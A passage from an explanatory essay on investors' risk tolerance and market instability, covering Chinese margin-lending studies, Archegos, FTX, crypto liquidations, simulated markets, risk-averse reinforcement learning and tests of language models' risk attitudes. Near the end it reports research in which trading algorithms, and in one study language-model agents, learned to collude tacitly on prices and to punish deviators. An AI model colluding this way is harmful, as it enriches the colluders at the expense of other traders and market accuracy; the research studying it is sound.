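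Bolder borrowers may have chosen lenders with looser limits, which would distort that comparison. In their 2018 paper, Bian and colleagues therefore replaced each borrower's limit with the average limit for all accounts opened on the same day, which depends more on how easy credit was that day than on any one borrower's character. The pattern remained, which is good evidence that limits caused some of the selling, whatever the borrowers' attitudes to risk.

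Risk tolerance may still help explain who borrowed. Among investors with newly opened brokerage accounts that allowed borrowing, those who borrowed held 13 percent of their money in cash, while the others held 62 percent. The borrowers were also less experienced, more often male and more likely to own volatile shares. Bian and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with differences in risk preferences.

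Chinese shares had returned only 1.3 percent a year since 2000, while brokers charged 8 to 9 percent for loans and shadow lenders about 25 percent. Even a risk-neutral investor would not borrow at 8 percent to earn 1.3 percent. These borrowers must have expected much higher returns than in the past, or enjoyed gambling for its own sake. The market had more than doubled in the previous year, so optimism seems the more likely explanation for most of them.

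### What the selling did to prices

Forced selling should lower a stock's price temporarily, while bad news about the company should lower it permanently. In the 2018 paper, Bian and colleagues ranked stocks by the fraction of their shares held in accounts close to a limit. The top tenth underperformed the bottom tenth by about 5 percentage points within 10 to 15 trading days, but the gap had closed after 30 to 40 trading days.

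A change in regulation provides a further test. On the evening of Friday 12 June 2015, the regulator published draft rules that would ban new shadow accounts, and the crash began the following Monday. Stocks with many owners near their limits performed measurably worse than others in the week after the announcement, but not in the two weeks before it.

Shadow borrowers had this effect even though they held only about a fifth as much stock as brokerage borrowers. Until late June, the shadow accounts close to their limits held more than ten times as much stock as the brokerage accounts close to theirs. A small group of highly indebted investors can therefore have a larger effect than a much larger group with moderate debts.

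The selling also spread to stocks that had not fallen. Trading in a Chinese stock nearly stopped once its price had moved 10 percent in a day, so investors who needed cash sold whatever they still could. For each stock, Bian and colleagues calculated the losses that its indebted owners had made on their other shares. These losses predicted a lower price for the stock the next day, but only when the market was falling, and the effect reversed within about a month. The losses of similar investors without loans did not predict the stock's price.

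Moderate investors who owned the same shares could therefore lose money because of other investors' debts. Prices later recovered, so the lasting harm fell on those who had to sell during that month.

These results compare one stock with another, so they don't show how much of the whole crash came from forced selling. The index stayed far below its peak for the next three years, which suggests, according to the 2018 paper, that shares had been overpriced and might have fallen even without forced selling, though probably more slowly.

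Borrowing can also steady a market. In *Trader Leverage and Liquidity* (2017), Kahraman and Tookes compared Indian stocks just above and just below the cutoff for buying with borrowed money. Stocks that qualified were easier to trade, because borrowers tended to buy when prices fell, but the benefit reversed in crises. Bian and colleagues cite work by Hardouvelis and Theodossiou, who found that stricter US borrowing rules went with lower volatility only in normal and rising markets.

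### Who gained from the Chinese boom and crash

*Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2021) examines all of the roughly 40 million accounts on the Shanghai exchange from July 2014 to December 2015. It compares what households earned by trading with what they would have earned by keeping their original shares. The smallest accounts, which made up 85 percent of the total, lost 250 billion yuan, or 28 percent of their initial holdings. The largest 0.5 percent gained 254 billion yuan, or 31 percent. In the calmer period before the boom, the largest accounts gained at most 3 percent over any 18 months.

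It would be easy to conclude that bold investors had taken money from cautious ones, but the study attributes most of the transfer to other causes:

| Source of the transfer | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Larger average exposure to the market | 50 billion yuan |
| Better timing of purchases and sales | 50 billion yuan |
| Better choice of stocks | 150 billion yuan |

Only the first row resembles a reward for bearing risk. An and colleagues constructed one portfolio for the large accounts and one for the small accounts. When the market moved by 10 percent, the first moved by about 12 percent and the second by 9 percent. Even this difference may come from access to cash, since wealthy people can more easily add money during a boom. Risk tolerance therefore explains at most about a fifth of the transfer.

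The largest accounts put a net 709 billion yuan into shares before the peak and took out 473 billion after it. The smallest accounts withdrew 128 billion during the boom and put back 32 billion during the crash. The stocks that large accounts bought also tended to do better the following week, while those that small accounts bought tended to do worse.

Swedish evidence points to a larger role for risk. Equitable Growth's *Risk, Return and Skill in the Portfolios of the Swedish Wealthy* describes research by Bach, Calvet and Sodini, who found that the richest households earned more by bearing more market risk, and found no evidence that they were better at picking stocks. The findings may differ because the Swedish records show each portfolio only once a year and so miss most of the kind of trading that mattered in China.

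An and colleagues had no data on borrowing, so they could not tell how many of the small investors who lost money were also in debt. Mid-sized accounts also do not necessarily belong to people with moderate risk tolerance. The study shows that a boom and crash can make small investors much poorer, but it does not show that bold investors caused their losses.

### From individual accounts to the whole market

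In theory, when bold investors own more of the wealth in a frictionless market, share prices rise and later returns fall. Nobody observes every investor's risk tolerance, so researchers use wealth inequality as a substitute. According to *Asset Prices and Wealth Inequality*, the average American household has 40 percent of its wealth in shares, compared with 75 percent for the richest 0.01 percent. A 10 percent rise in share prices therefore increases the richest group's share of total wealth by about 3.5 percent.

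Toda and Walsh (2014), in *Asset Pricing and the One Percent*, found that when the share of American income going to the top 1 percent was one percentage point above its trend, the return on stocks over the following year, relative to safe assets, was 5.6 percentage points lower on average. The relationship held after they allowed for other known predictors of returns, such as the ratio of stock prices to dividends.

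That estimate seems too large for the theory alone to explain. In the two-investor market, moving 1 percent of all wealth from the cautious investor to the bold one lowers the required premium by about 1.2 percent of its level, so a premium of 6 percent a year falls by only 0.07 percentage points. Income shares differ from wealth shares, and the real gap in risk tolerance may be wider, but these differences would have to be enormous to account for the whole estimate.

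A boom could also raise top incomes and share prices together, without either causing the other. The version published in 2020 addresses this problem by using changes in estate tax as a source of variation in inequality. The method works only if those tax changes affect later returns only through inequality, which is debatable because a tax change can itself move share prices. Toda and Walsh (2017), in *The Equity Premium and the One Percent*, derive the same prediction whether investors differ in risk aversion or in beliefs. The evidence therefore suggests that prices depend on how much wealth enthusiastic shareholders own, but it does not show whether their enthusiasm comes from risk tolerance or from their beliefs.

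Research on the leverage cycle has the same weakness. Abbot repeated his test on American data, using the interest rate instead of share prices to indicate which investors were setting prices. Leverage rose with growth when interest rates were high and fell as growth rose when they were low, as his model predicts, and this time the pattern was clear for non-financial corporations too. But both indicators followed long trends between 1952 and 2017, so changes in lending practices between decades could produce a similar result.

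The late 1990s may be another example. Share prices, volatility, trading and differences between fund managers' portfolios all increased together, which many economists took as a sign of irrational speculation. Veronesi's model offers a plausible alternative explanation, in which growing uncertainty has these effects without anyone making a mistake. But the model's fit with the pattern does not prove that risk tolerance caused it.

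### Archegos

Individual failures provide details that market-wide data lack. Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. According to a 2022 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Archegos had about $1.5 billion of its own capital and $10 billion of market exposure in March 2020. A year later it had more than $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of exposure, concentrated in a few companies.

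Archegos built most of this exposure with total return swaps. In such a contract, a bank usually buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to its client, who puts up margin. The bank appears as the owner of the shares, so other banks cannot see how much the client has bet on the same company.

When Archegos was at its peak, a fall of about 23 percent across its positions would have wiped out its capital. In the week of 22 March 2021, the media company ViacomCBS, one of its largest holdings, announced a sale of new shares, and ViacomCBS's share price then fell by more than half in four days. Archegos could not meet its banks' demands for cash, and the banks sold the shares. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

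Hwang had nearly all of his own fortune at stake, unlike a fund manager who risks only a fee. Archegos is therefore better evidence of extreme boldness than most trading disasters, although extreme confidence in a few companies could also explain his trades.

Other causes made the positions much larger than boldness alone could have:

- **Fraud:** A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. Prosecutors showed that Archegos had misled its banks about the size and concentration of its positions.
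- **Limited liability:** Once Archegos had lost its capital, the banks bore every further loss.
- **Weak controls:** A report commissioned by Credit Suisse's board in 2021 found that the bank had accepted margin of about 7.5 percent on many swaps, and had fixed the amount at the start.

A margin fixed in dollars protects a bank less as prices rise. If a client puts up $7.50 for a $100 share and the price doubles, the bank pays out the $100 gain and keeps $7.50 against a $200 position. The loss from a 4 percent fall would then exceed the margin. Archegos used its gains to support more purchases, so rising prices increased both its buying power and its banks' exposure.

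In China, heavily exposed stocks fell only temporarily, which suggested that forced selling had pushed their prices too low. ViacomCBS's share price did not return to its March 2021 peak, so it is more likely that Archegos's buying had pushed the price too high and that people who bought near the peak lost money as a result.

### FTX and Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research. Unlike Hwang, he had described his attitude to risk in public. In December 2020 he discussed on Twitter how much someone with $100,000 should stake on a bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly rule, the stake would be about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, because the value he placed on money was "closer to linear" than logarithmic.

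An investor with exactly linear utility would stake all $100,000. A CRRA investor would stake half if her risk tolerance were about 1.3, only moderately above the Kelly investor's 1. His answer was therefore less extreme than the reason he gave for it. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, later testified that he had said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world, if winning made it more than twice as good.

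Whatever his true attitude to risk, Bankman-Fried also needed a way to bet with customers' deposits. FTX normally closed a customer's positions automatically when losses used up the collateral. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, stated in a November 2022 court filing that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from parts of this system. Alameda could therefore hold on to losing positions and run up a debt to the exchange, and FTX covered that debt with other customers' money.

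Forced selling in China harmed other investors by lowering prices, whereas other customers at FTX suffered partly because nobody forced Alameda to sell. An automatic limit would have confined more of the loss to Alameda, although closing such large positions might also have pushed prices down.

When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them and went bankrupt. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. At his sentencing in 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

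The bankruptcy plan later promised most customers full repayment with interest, but it valued their claims at November 2022 prices. A customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of about $17,000, although bitcoin was worth more than $60,000 when the court approved the plan in October 2024.

A willingness to take huge risks may help explain why Bankman-Fried expanded so aggressively. But the customers' losses required fraud, since they had not agreed to lend Alameda their money. Stealing the deposits did not require a high risk tolerance, and someone could have made the same bets with their own money without harming the customers.

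### The cryptocurrency liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply within hours. CoinGlass, a data company, counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. This figure is the total size of the positions, not the money lost. If every trader had borrowed enough to hold positions worth ten times their own money, $19 billion of positions would have been backed by $1.9 billion of traders' funds.

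Most of these positions were futures, in which one trader's gain is another's loss. Suppose a trader puts up $100 to bet $1,000 on a rising price. A 10 percent fall uses up her $100. If the price falls 15 percent before the exchange can close her position, the loss exceeds her $100 by $50, which the exchange usually cannot collect from her.

Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover such gaps. If the fund runs short, an exchange may close the position of a trader who bet on a fall, at the price where the losing trader's money ran out. In the example, the winner keeps $100 of profit and gives up the other $50. Exchanges including Hyperliquid used this procedure, called automatic deleveraging, that day.

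Exchanges usually close the positions of winners with large profits and high leverage first, so the procedure partly targets bold traders. But it can also hurt someone who is using futures to avoid risk. Suppose a trader owns $1,000 of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall, so that her gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes her bet, she still owns the bitcoin but has lost her protection, and another 10 percent drop costs her nearly $100.

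These events can be explained without fraud. By design, traders have limited liability and can usually lose no more than their collateral. Weak controls also mattered. Binance, the largest exchange, valued some collateral using prices from its own market. When USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere, some traders lost positions because of Binance's local price. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

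Archegos and FTX each depended on one person's decisions, whereas the October losses came from more than a million accounts, most of them small. Many small traders can produce a wave of forced selling if they have all borrowed against similar assets.

### Why failures are a biased sample

Archegos, FTX and the October liquidations are well known because they went badly. Equally bold bets that paid off rarely lead to court cases or official inquiries, so we can't calculate a failure rate from famous failures. This is the reverse of the survivorship bias among the coin gamblers, where only the winners were visible.

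Studying only collapsed funds cannot show whether extreme risk makes collapse more likely. Investigators also need to know how many funds in the whole market took such risks. Suppose ten funds collapse in a market of 1,000, and eight of the ten had taken extreme risks. If 800 of the 1,000 funds had taken similar risks, bold and cautious funds failed at the same rate of 1 percent. If only 100 had done so, the bold funds failed at a rate of 8 percent and the cautious ones at about 0.2 percent.

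If Hwang had sold everything in early March 2021, and found buyers at those prices, people might have remembered him for turning $1.5 billion into more than $30 billion in a year. FTX also made at least one risky investment that succeeded. It bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic for $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

Knowing the outcome can also distort how people describe someone's character. After a collapse, investigators look for signs of recklessness in behaviour that admirers would have called vision had it succeeded. Bankman-Fried's remarks on Twitter are useful partly because he made them almost two years before FTX failed.

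The Chinese account studies avoid much of this problem because their records include borrowers who never came near their limits. A similar study of risk tolerance would have to measure investors' attitudes before a boom and then follow all of them, including those who took large risks and became rich.

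## Simulated markets and learning algorithms

A computer can simulate a market that nobody can solve on paper, such as one in which a thousand investors follow different rules and each trade changes the price that the next investor sees. The programmer writes a rule for each trader, lets them trade for thousands of simulated days, and then runs the same days again with one thing changed, which cannot be done in a real market.

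The weakness of simulated markets is that their results may follow from the rules the programmer chose. If every simulated trader sells after a loss, the market will have crashes, even if real traders behave differently. Running the program many times shows that a result was not luck, but it doesn't test the rules, because every run uses the same ones.

### Three simulations that disagree

In *Risk Aversion Impact on Investment Strategy Performance*, Brandouy, Mathieu and Veryzhenko simulated 1,000 traders who weigh a portfolio's expected return against its variance. A number A, from 0.1 to 10, sets how heavily variance counts. The paper calls traders with A near zero risk-lovers, though they are close to risk-neutral. All the traders start with the same cash and shares, estimate returns from the last 100 days, and rebalance once a day.

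To see which attitude survives, Brandouy and colleagues sorted the traders into ten groups by A and let the groups compete. After each round, a group grows or shrinks in proportion to the wealth it has gained. Small advantages compound under this rule, so a group that does 1 percent better than another in every round is about 145 times as large after 500 rounds. In other contests, they ranked the groups by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. They also ran each contest with and without short-selling:

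| | Ranked by wealth | Ranked by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No short-selling | Only traders with A between 4 and 6 last beyond 500 rounds | Cautious traders come out slightly ahead |
| Short-selling allowed | The boldest traders win | The boldest traders soon disappear |

According to the paper's abstract, only moderates survive when short-selling is allowed, but the detailed results show this only for the wealth contest without short-selling. In that contest, traders with A below 2 or above 8 are gone after about 100 rounds. With short-selling, some of the boldest traders lose everything while others just as bold become far richer than anyone else, much like the gamblers who staked all they had.

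Which traders do best also depends on whether groups compete for wealth. When Brandouy and colleagues kept the population fixed for 1,500 days and banned short-selling, more cautious traders ended up richer on average. But the most cautious traders disappeared when the groups competed for wealth, and the paper does not explain why. In earlier simulations by Chen and Huang, only CRRA investors with a risk aversion close to 1 survived, in line with the market-selection theorems. The evidence favouring moderate risk aversion is therefore fragile, and it concerns traders' wealth rather than price stability.

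Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics in financial markets with heterogeneities in strategies and risk tolerance*, measured prices and concluded that they swing less when investors differ in risk tolerance. In one version of their market, each of 1,000 investors has a reference price, which is what she thinks a share is worth. She tends to buy when the market price is below it and sell when it is above, but she can never own more than one share or owe more than one. In each step, the program multiplies the price by e^(10 × (buyers − sellers) / 1,000), so 100 more buyers than sellers multiply it by about 2.7.

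Risk tolerance here means how far an investor lets her reference price differ from the recent average price. For each investor, the program draws a number g between zero and a chosen maximum. An investor with g = 100 can have a reference price anywhere from 0.37 to 2.7 times the recent average. When Xu and colleagues raised the maximum from 500 to 1,100, the standard deviation of the price fell from about 200,000 to 0.01.

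This is weak evidence about risk attitudes, because the investors never weigh a gamble against a sure amount. Raising the maximum g raises both its average and its spread, so the calm might come from greater tolerance instead of greater variety. Some of the calm is also just a lack of trading. An investor with g = 1,000 may believe that a share is worth 22,000 times its recent price, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that trading can stop altogether when values of g are widely spread.

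Another version of their market gives better evidence that variety helps, although its traders vary in their trading rules rather than in their risk tolerance. Each trader buys after one remembered pattern of price rises and falls, and sells after another. If traders remember only the last two price changes, there are four possible patterns, which leads many traders to trade the same way at once, and the standard deviation of the price is about 22. If they remember ten changes, there are 1,024 patterns and the standard deviation falls to about 0.1.

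Forer, Budnick and colleagues (2025), in *Financial instability transition under heterogeneous investments and portfolio diversification*, found that a different kind of variety makes markets less stable. Their simulated banks own overlapping sets of assets and all aim for the same leverage (assets divided by the bank's own capital). A loss therefore sets off forced selling that spreads from bank to bank, as it did among the indebted funds described earlier. The shock dies out if each wave of selling causes a smaller one, but price swings grow without limit if each wave causes a larger one.

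Forer and colleagues held the average investment fixed and varied the gap between large and small ones. In one example, about a quarter of the investments were ten times as large as the rest. Wider gaps generally made the market less stable, because a shock spreads from bank to bank through the small investments and then causes heavy selling through the large ones.

All these banks have the same appetite for risk, so the model does not test mixed risk tolerance either, but its selling rule suggests what the effect might be. To get back to its target, a bank sells an amount equal to its loss multiplied by one less than its leverage, so raising every bank's leverage from 4 to 5 would strengthen the feedback by a third. If one bank has leverage of 3 and another of the same size has 5, they sell as much in total as two banks with leverage of 4, provided they own the same assets. If they own different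 assets, the bold bank's assets become less stable and the cautious bank's become more stable. On this reasoning, mixed leverage does the most harm when bold banks crowd into assets that cautious ones avoid.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Xu and colleagues' market, variety leads some people to buy while others sell, so their trades cancel out. In Forer and colleagues' market, every bank sells after a loss, so unequal holdings only concentrate the selling. None of the three simulations tested risk tolerance directly, which would require varying the spread of risk tolerance while keeping its average fixed.

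### Why caution helps algorithms learn

The traders in these simulations follow rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns its own by trying actions and repeating those that earn high rewards. When several such agents learn together, each faces opponents who keep changing, and their strategies may never stabilise. Computing a Nash equilibrium in advance does not always avoid this problem, because no known method can find one quickly in every game, even when there are only two players.

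*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) proposed a different target, the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, in which agents have risk-sensitive objectives and choose partly at random.

For the risk-sensitive part, each agent imagines an adversary who can change how the opponents play, but who pays a penalty for moving them away from their real behaviour. The agent's risk-adjusted loss is the worst that this adversary can do:

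loss = max over p of [ −(average payoff if opponents play p) − D(p, q) ]

Here q is the opponents' real behaviour and D is the penalty. Mazumdar and colleagues allow many kinds of penalty. One is relative entropy divided by a number τ, where relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With this penalty, the loss is minus the entropic risk measure with β = −τ. A larger τ lowers the penalty on the adversary's changes and makes the agent more cautious.

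In the coordination game described earlier, A yields 4 or 0, and B yields 3 or 2, depending on whether the opponent plays A or B. Take an agent with β = −0.5 whose opponent is equally likely to play either. For A, the adversary cuts the chance that the opponent plays A from 50 to 12 percent, which lowers the agent's average payoff from 2 to 0.48. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.66 gives the agent's value for A, which is 1.13 after rounding. The agent values B at 2.44.

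The agent dislikes only the randomness that others create. If it also disliked its own randomness, there might be no equilibrium, as with the driver who never wanted to choose at random whether to pay for parking.

The agent chooses partly at random, usually picking the action it values most but sometimes another. In the most common version, it picks each action with probability proportional to e^(value/ε), where ε sets the amount of randomness. With ε = 1, the agent in the example plays A 21 percent of the time, and with ε = 0.1 it almost never does. Because of this randomness, a tiny change in an opponent's behaviour can't switch the agent from always playing A to always playing B.

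Mazumdar and colleagues prove that when agents are cautious enough and their choices are random enough, simple learning rules can find an equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and actions. Caution alone guarantees that an equilibrium exists but not that it can be computed, and the amount of randomness needed to make one computable without caution depends on the game. Their proof treats the imagined adversaries as extra players. In this larger game, gains and losses offset closely enough that the agents' average behaviour settles at an equilibrium, as it does in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

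For two agents with entropic preferences and a slightly different form of randomness, the condition works out as

τ₁ × τ₂ × ε₁ × ε₂ ≥ 1

If one agent becomes half as cautious, either agent can compensate by becoming twice as random. The condition does not depend on the game's payoffs, so a designer can choose the levels of caution and randomness without knowing the game. But if either agent is risk-neutral, the product is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. With more than two agents, the guarantee requires each agent to be more random as the others become bolder. A bold agent can therefore make it harder to guarantee that moderate agents will learn successfully, although they may still do so without the guarantee.

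### What caution costs

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games with too many situations to list. Agents in such games have to estimate how good each situation is, and small errors in those estimates can have large effects. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose the first option, α if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. An algorithm that always selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff switches completely from the first option to the second when its estimate of α rises from 0.99 to 1.01. Gonzales and colleagues prove that the risk-averse equilibrium changes gradually instead.

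One test was a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Two agents who hunt stag together get 4 points each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and an agent who hunts hare always gets 2. The less cautious agents learned to hunt stag, and each team scored about 60 in total. The most cautious agents settled for hunting hare, and their teams scored about 20.

Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner repeat a fixed action part of the time. The cautious teams kept most of their earnings, while the bolder teams lost a large share of theirs. But losing a larger share doesn't necessarily mean earning less, since a team that keeps half of 60 still has more than one that keeps all of 20.

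Caution reduced earnings less in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. With their usual partners, moderately risk-averse agents earned about as much as less cautious ones. When a partner repeated a fixed action 30 percent of the time, the moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their earnings. Agents with random choices but no risk aversion kept less than 40 percent, so the benefit seems to come from caution rather than randomness.

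In these experiments, risk aversion stabilises learning. It makes agents less sensitive to unreliable partners, though it can leave them in a safe equilibrium with a lower payoff, as Mohammadi and colleagues' theory predicts. Gonzales and colleagues left risk-seeking agents and groups with unequal risk attitudes to future work, so nobody has shown whether a single risk-tolerant agent would undo this stabilising effect.

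*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training language models, treating it as a game in which two versions of a model compete to give the preferred answer. The paper proves that risk-averse versions of this game also have a single equilibrium. In its tests, risk-averse training improved safety scores without significantly reducing how often the model's answers won.

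### Whether similarity is the real problem

Traders with moderate attitudes to risk can still cause a crash if they all follow the same selling rule, as the banks with value-at-risk limits did. Kohli (2026) examined this in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* by simulating AI wealth managers, programs that choose investments and trade for millions of clients.

Each program uses one of a few AI models to assess 20 stocks, and it checks its client's risk every day. Some programs cut a client's shareholdings when the portfolio becomes too volatile. Others halve them when the portfolio has fallen more than 15 percent from its peak.

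The clients differ in risk tolerance, and normally keep between 30 and 90 percent of their wealth in shares. The programs set each client's volatility limit in proportion to her normal shareholding. A bold client and a cautious one with the same mix of stocks therefore reach their limits together, when the volatility of those stocks passes about 20 percent a year, so their different attitudes to risk don't spread out the selling. If volatility rises to 40 percent, the programs sell half of each client's shares.

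Kohli measured how far the programs pushed down the whole market over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases. This fall was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with traditional automated advisers, which worked from the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Doubling the programs' share of the market made the fall about 39 percent larger. In a replay of the 2020 crash, programs managing 10 percent of the market deepened it by about 8.6 percentage points.

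Using a wider range of AI providers barely helped, changing the size of the fall by 0.2 percent. A combination of three other measures cut it by 63 percent, at no measurable cost to clients:

- giving the programs different settings for their selling rules
- spreading their trades over several days
- adding a circuit breaker based on their combined trading

The choice of provider matters little because the models' opinions mostly move money between stocks. Investors can crowd into particular stocks when they share opinions, but shared selling rules make them leave the whole market at once.

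Kohli's model is good evidence that synchronised selling can deepen a crash even when investors are not unusually bold. But the comparisons hold clients' risk tolerance fixed, so they cannot show whether bolder clients would make the crash worse.

### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Similar algorithms can also distort prices without causing a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several traders know what an asset is worth and others do not. The informed traders use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. When these traders compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which moves the price towards the asset's true value and reduces their profits. If they all trade less, the price stays less accurate and they earn more. The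 algorithms learned to trade less heavily without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

When there was little random trading and prices were not very accurate to begin with, the algorithms learned to punish one another. If the price moved too far from the level that suited them, they all traded heavily for a while, which reduced everyone's profits. This threat discouraged each algorithm from trading more.

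When random trading was heavier or prices were more accurate, the algorithms limited their trading for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues compare to risk aversion. Suppose that light trading always earns 10, while heavy trading earns 20 or 4 with equal chances, for an average of 12. An algorithm that tries heavy trading once and earns 4 may never try it again, so its estimate of the payoff stays too low. One that earns 20 will continue, but a later run of low payoffs can still make it stop. The algorithms therefore tend to abandon strategies with volatile payoffs, even when those strategies earn more on average.

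Reducing risk-taking can make a market work less well. Caution helped agents who shared a goal in the kitchen game, but in this market it benefits informed traders while making trading harder for everyone else and prices less accurate.

All the informed traders in Dou and colleagues' simulations use the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes collusion easier, though Dou and colleagues do not consider it essential. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compares matched and mixed pairs of algorithms in a game where sellers set prices. Two copies of a language model reached sustained collusion after about 195 rounds on average. A copy paired with a Q-learning agent never did so within 1,000 rounds, in ten runs under each of two set-ups. The agents in the mixed pair differed in how they learned and chose prices, so the result does not show that mixed risk attitudes would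 also prevent collusion.

Researchers also disagree about how learning algorithms come to collude. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites work that attributes the apparent punishments to how the algorithms learn. It also cites evidence that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, produces prices closer to the ordinary equilibrium.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a more general reason to worry about similarity. A market can produce sensible prices even if its traders are naive, as long as they make different mistakes, but agents trained on similar data may all make the same ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that few studies have observed such agents trading together in a live market, so it is hard to say whether this happens outside simulations.

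## Risk attitudes of language models

The programmer of a simulated trader chooses a number for its risk tolerance. Nobody normally does this for a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of human text and then trained further to be helpful. Any attitude to risk is a by-product of that training, and researchers have to infer it from the gambles the model accepts. People already let these models invest and negotiate for them, often without saying how much risk to take.

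### How cautious the models are

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster asked twelve models to choose between pairs of portfolios. The models saw each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

expected return − b × (variance + expected return²)

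with returns in percent, and found the b that best fitted each model's choices. A positive b means risk aversion. (The paper calls this number β, but it is not the β of the entropic measure.)

All twelve models were risk-averse, with b ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B). For example, the fitted formula implies that Qwen would swap a portfolio with an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent for one with a standard deviation of 10 percent only if the second returned at least 7.4 percent on average. Ministral would swap even if the second averaged a return of zero.

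Newer models are mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) tested nine models with gambles at even odds. In the basic version, the model chooses between a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount, which rises from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. A risk-neutral model, which compares only the average payoffs, switches from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens and scores about 9.5. OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that score. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, while the later GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49.

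Some models also changed their answers when the tokens belonged to somebody else. The table gives certainty equivalents for six of the nine:

| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person | Choosing for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
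| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Mikaelson and colleagues found that larger stakes made four of six models more cautious. They offered the models dollar gambles that paid either half or one and a half times a given average. As that average rose from $10 to $10 million, the discount Sonnet 5 accepted for a guaranteed payment grew from 10 to 24 percent. For Opus 5 and Gemini it grew from about 5 to 15 percent, and for GPT-5.6 from zero to 8 percent. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 stayed within 4 percent of risk-neutral at all stakes.

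Even Sonnet 5 at the highest stakes was not cautious by human standards. Taking $7.6 million for sure over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million implies a relative risk aversion of about 1.9, if the payoff is one's entire wealth. Nearly two-thirds of the Americans surveyed in 1992 gave answers implying a value above 3.7. The comparison is rough, because the survey answers were noisy and the models had nothing real to lose.

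### Why the studies disagree about consistency

Buchanan and Foster repeated their test on seven models with the same choices reworded. The table shows four of the models, with sizes in billions of parameters. Each entry is the lowest average return at which the model would accept the calmer portfolio in the example above, so a risk-neutral model would score 10 percent.

| Model | Main wording | Compact list | Neutral wording |
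|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 7.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | −0.2% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.8% | 9.9% | 4.9% |

Llama was the second most cautious of the seven models under the main wording of the prompt but the least cautious under the compact wording, so testing it with only one prompt would have led to a badly mistaken view of its risk tolerance.

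The order of the options also affected the models' choices. When two portfolios were about equally attractive and were shown again in swapped order, the seven models picked the same position, first or second, both times in 42 percent of pairs. This share fell to 14 percent for ordinary trade-offs between risk and return, and to zero when one portfolio was better on both. The models therefore have real preferences, but irrelevant details can override them when the choice is close. Letting four of the models reason before answering did not remove the position bias, and it made some more cautious and others less cautious.

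In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and investing a portfolio. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions, which the researchers graded from very cautious to very aggressive. Comparing decisions at the same level of perceived danger helps distinguish a model that underestimates risk from one that tolerates it.

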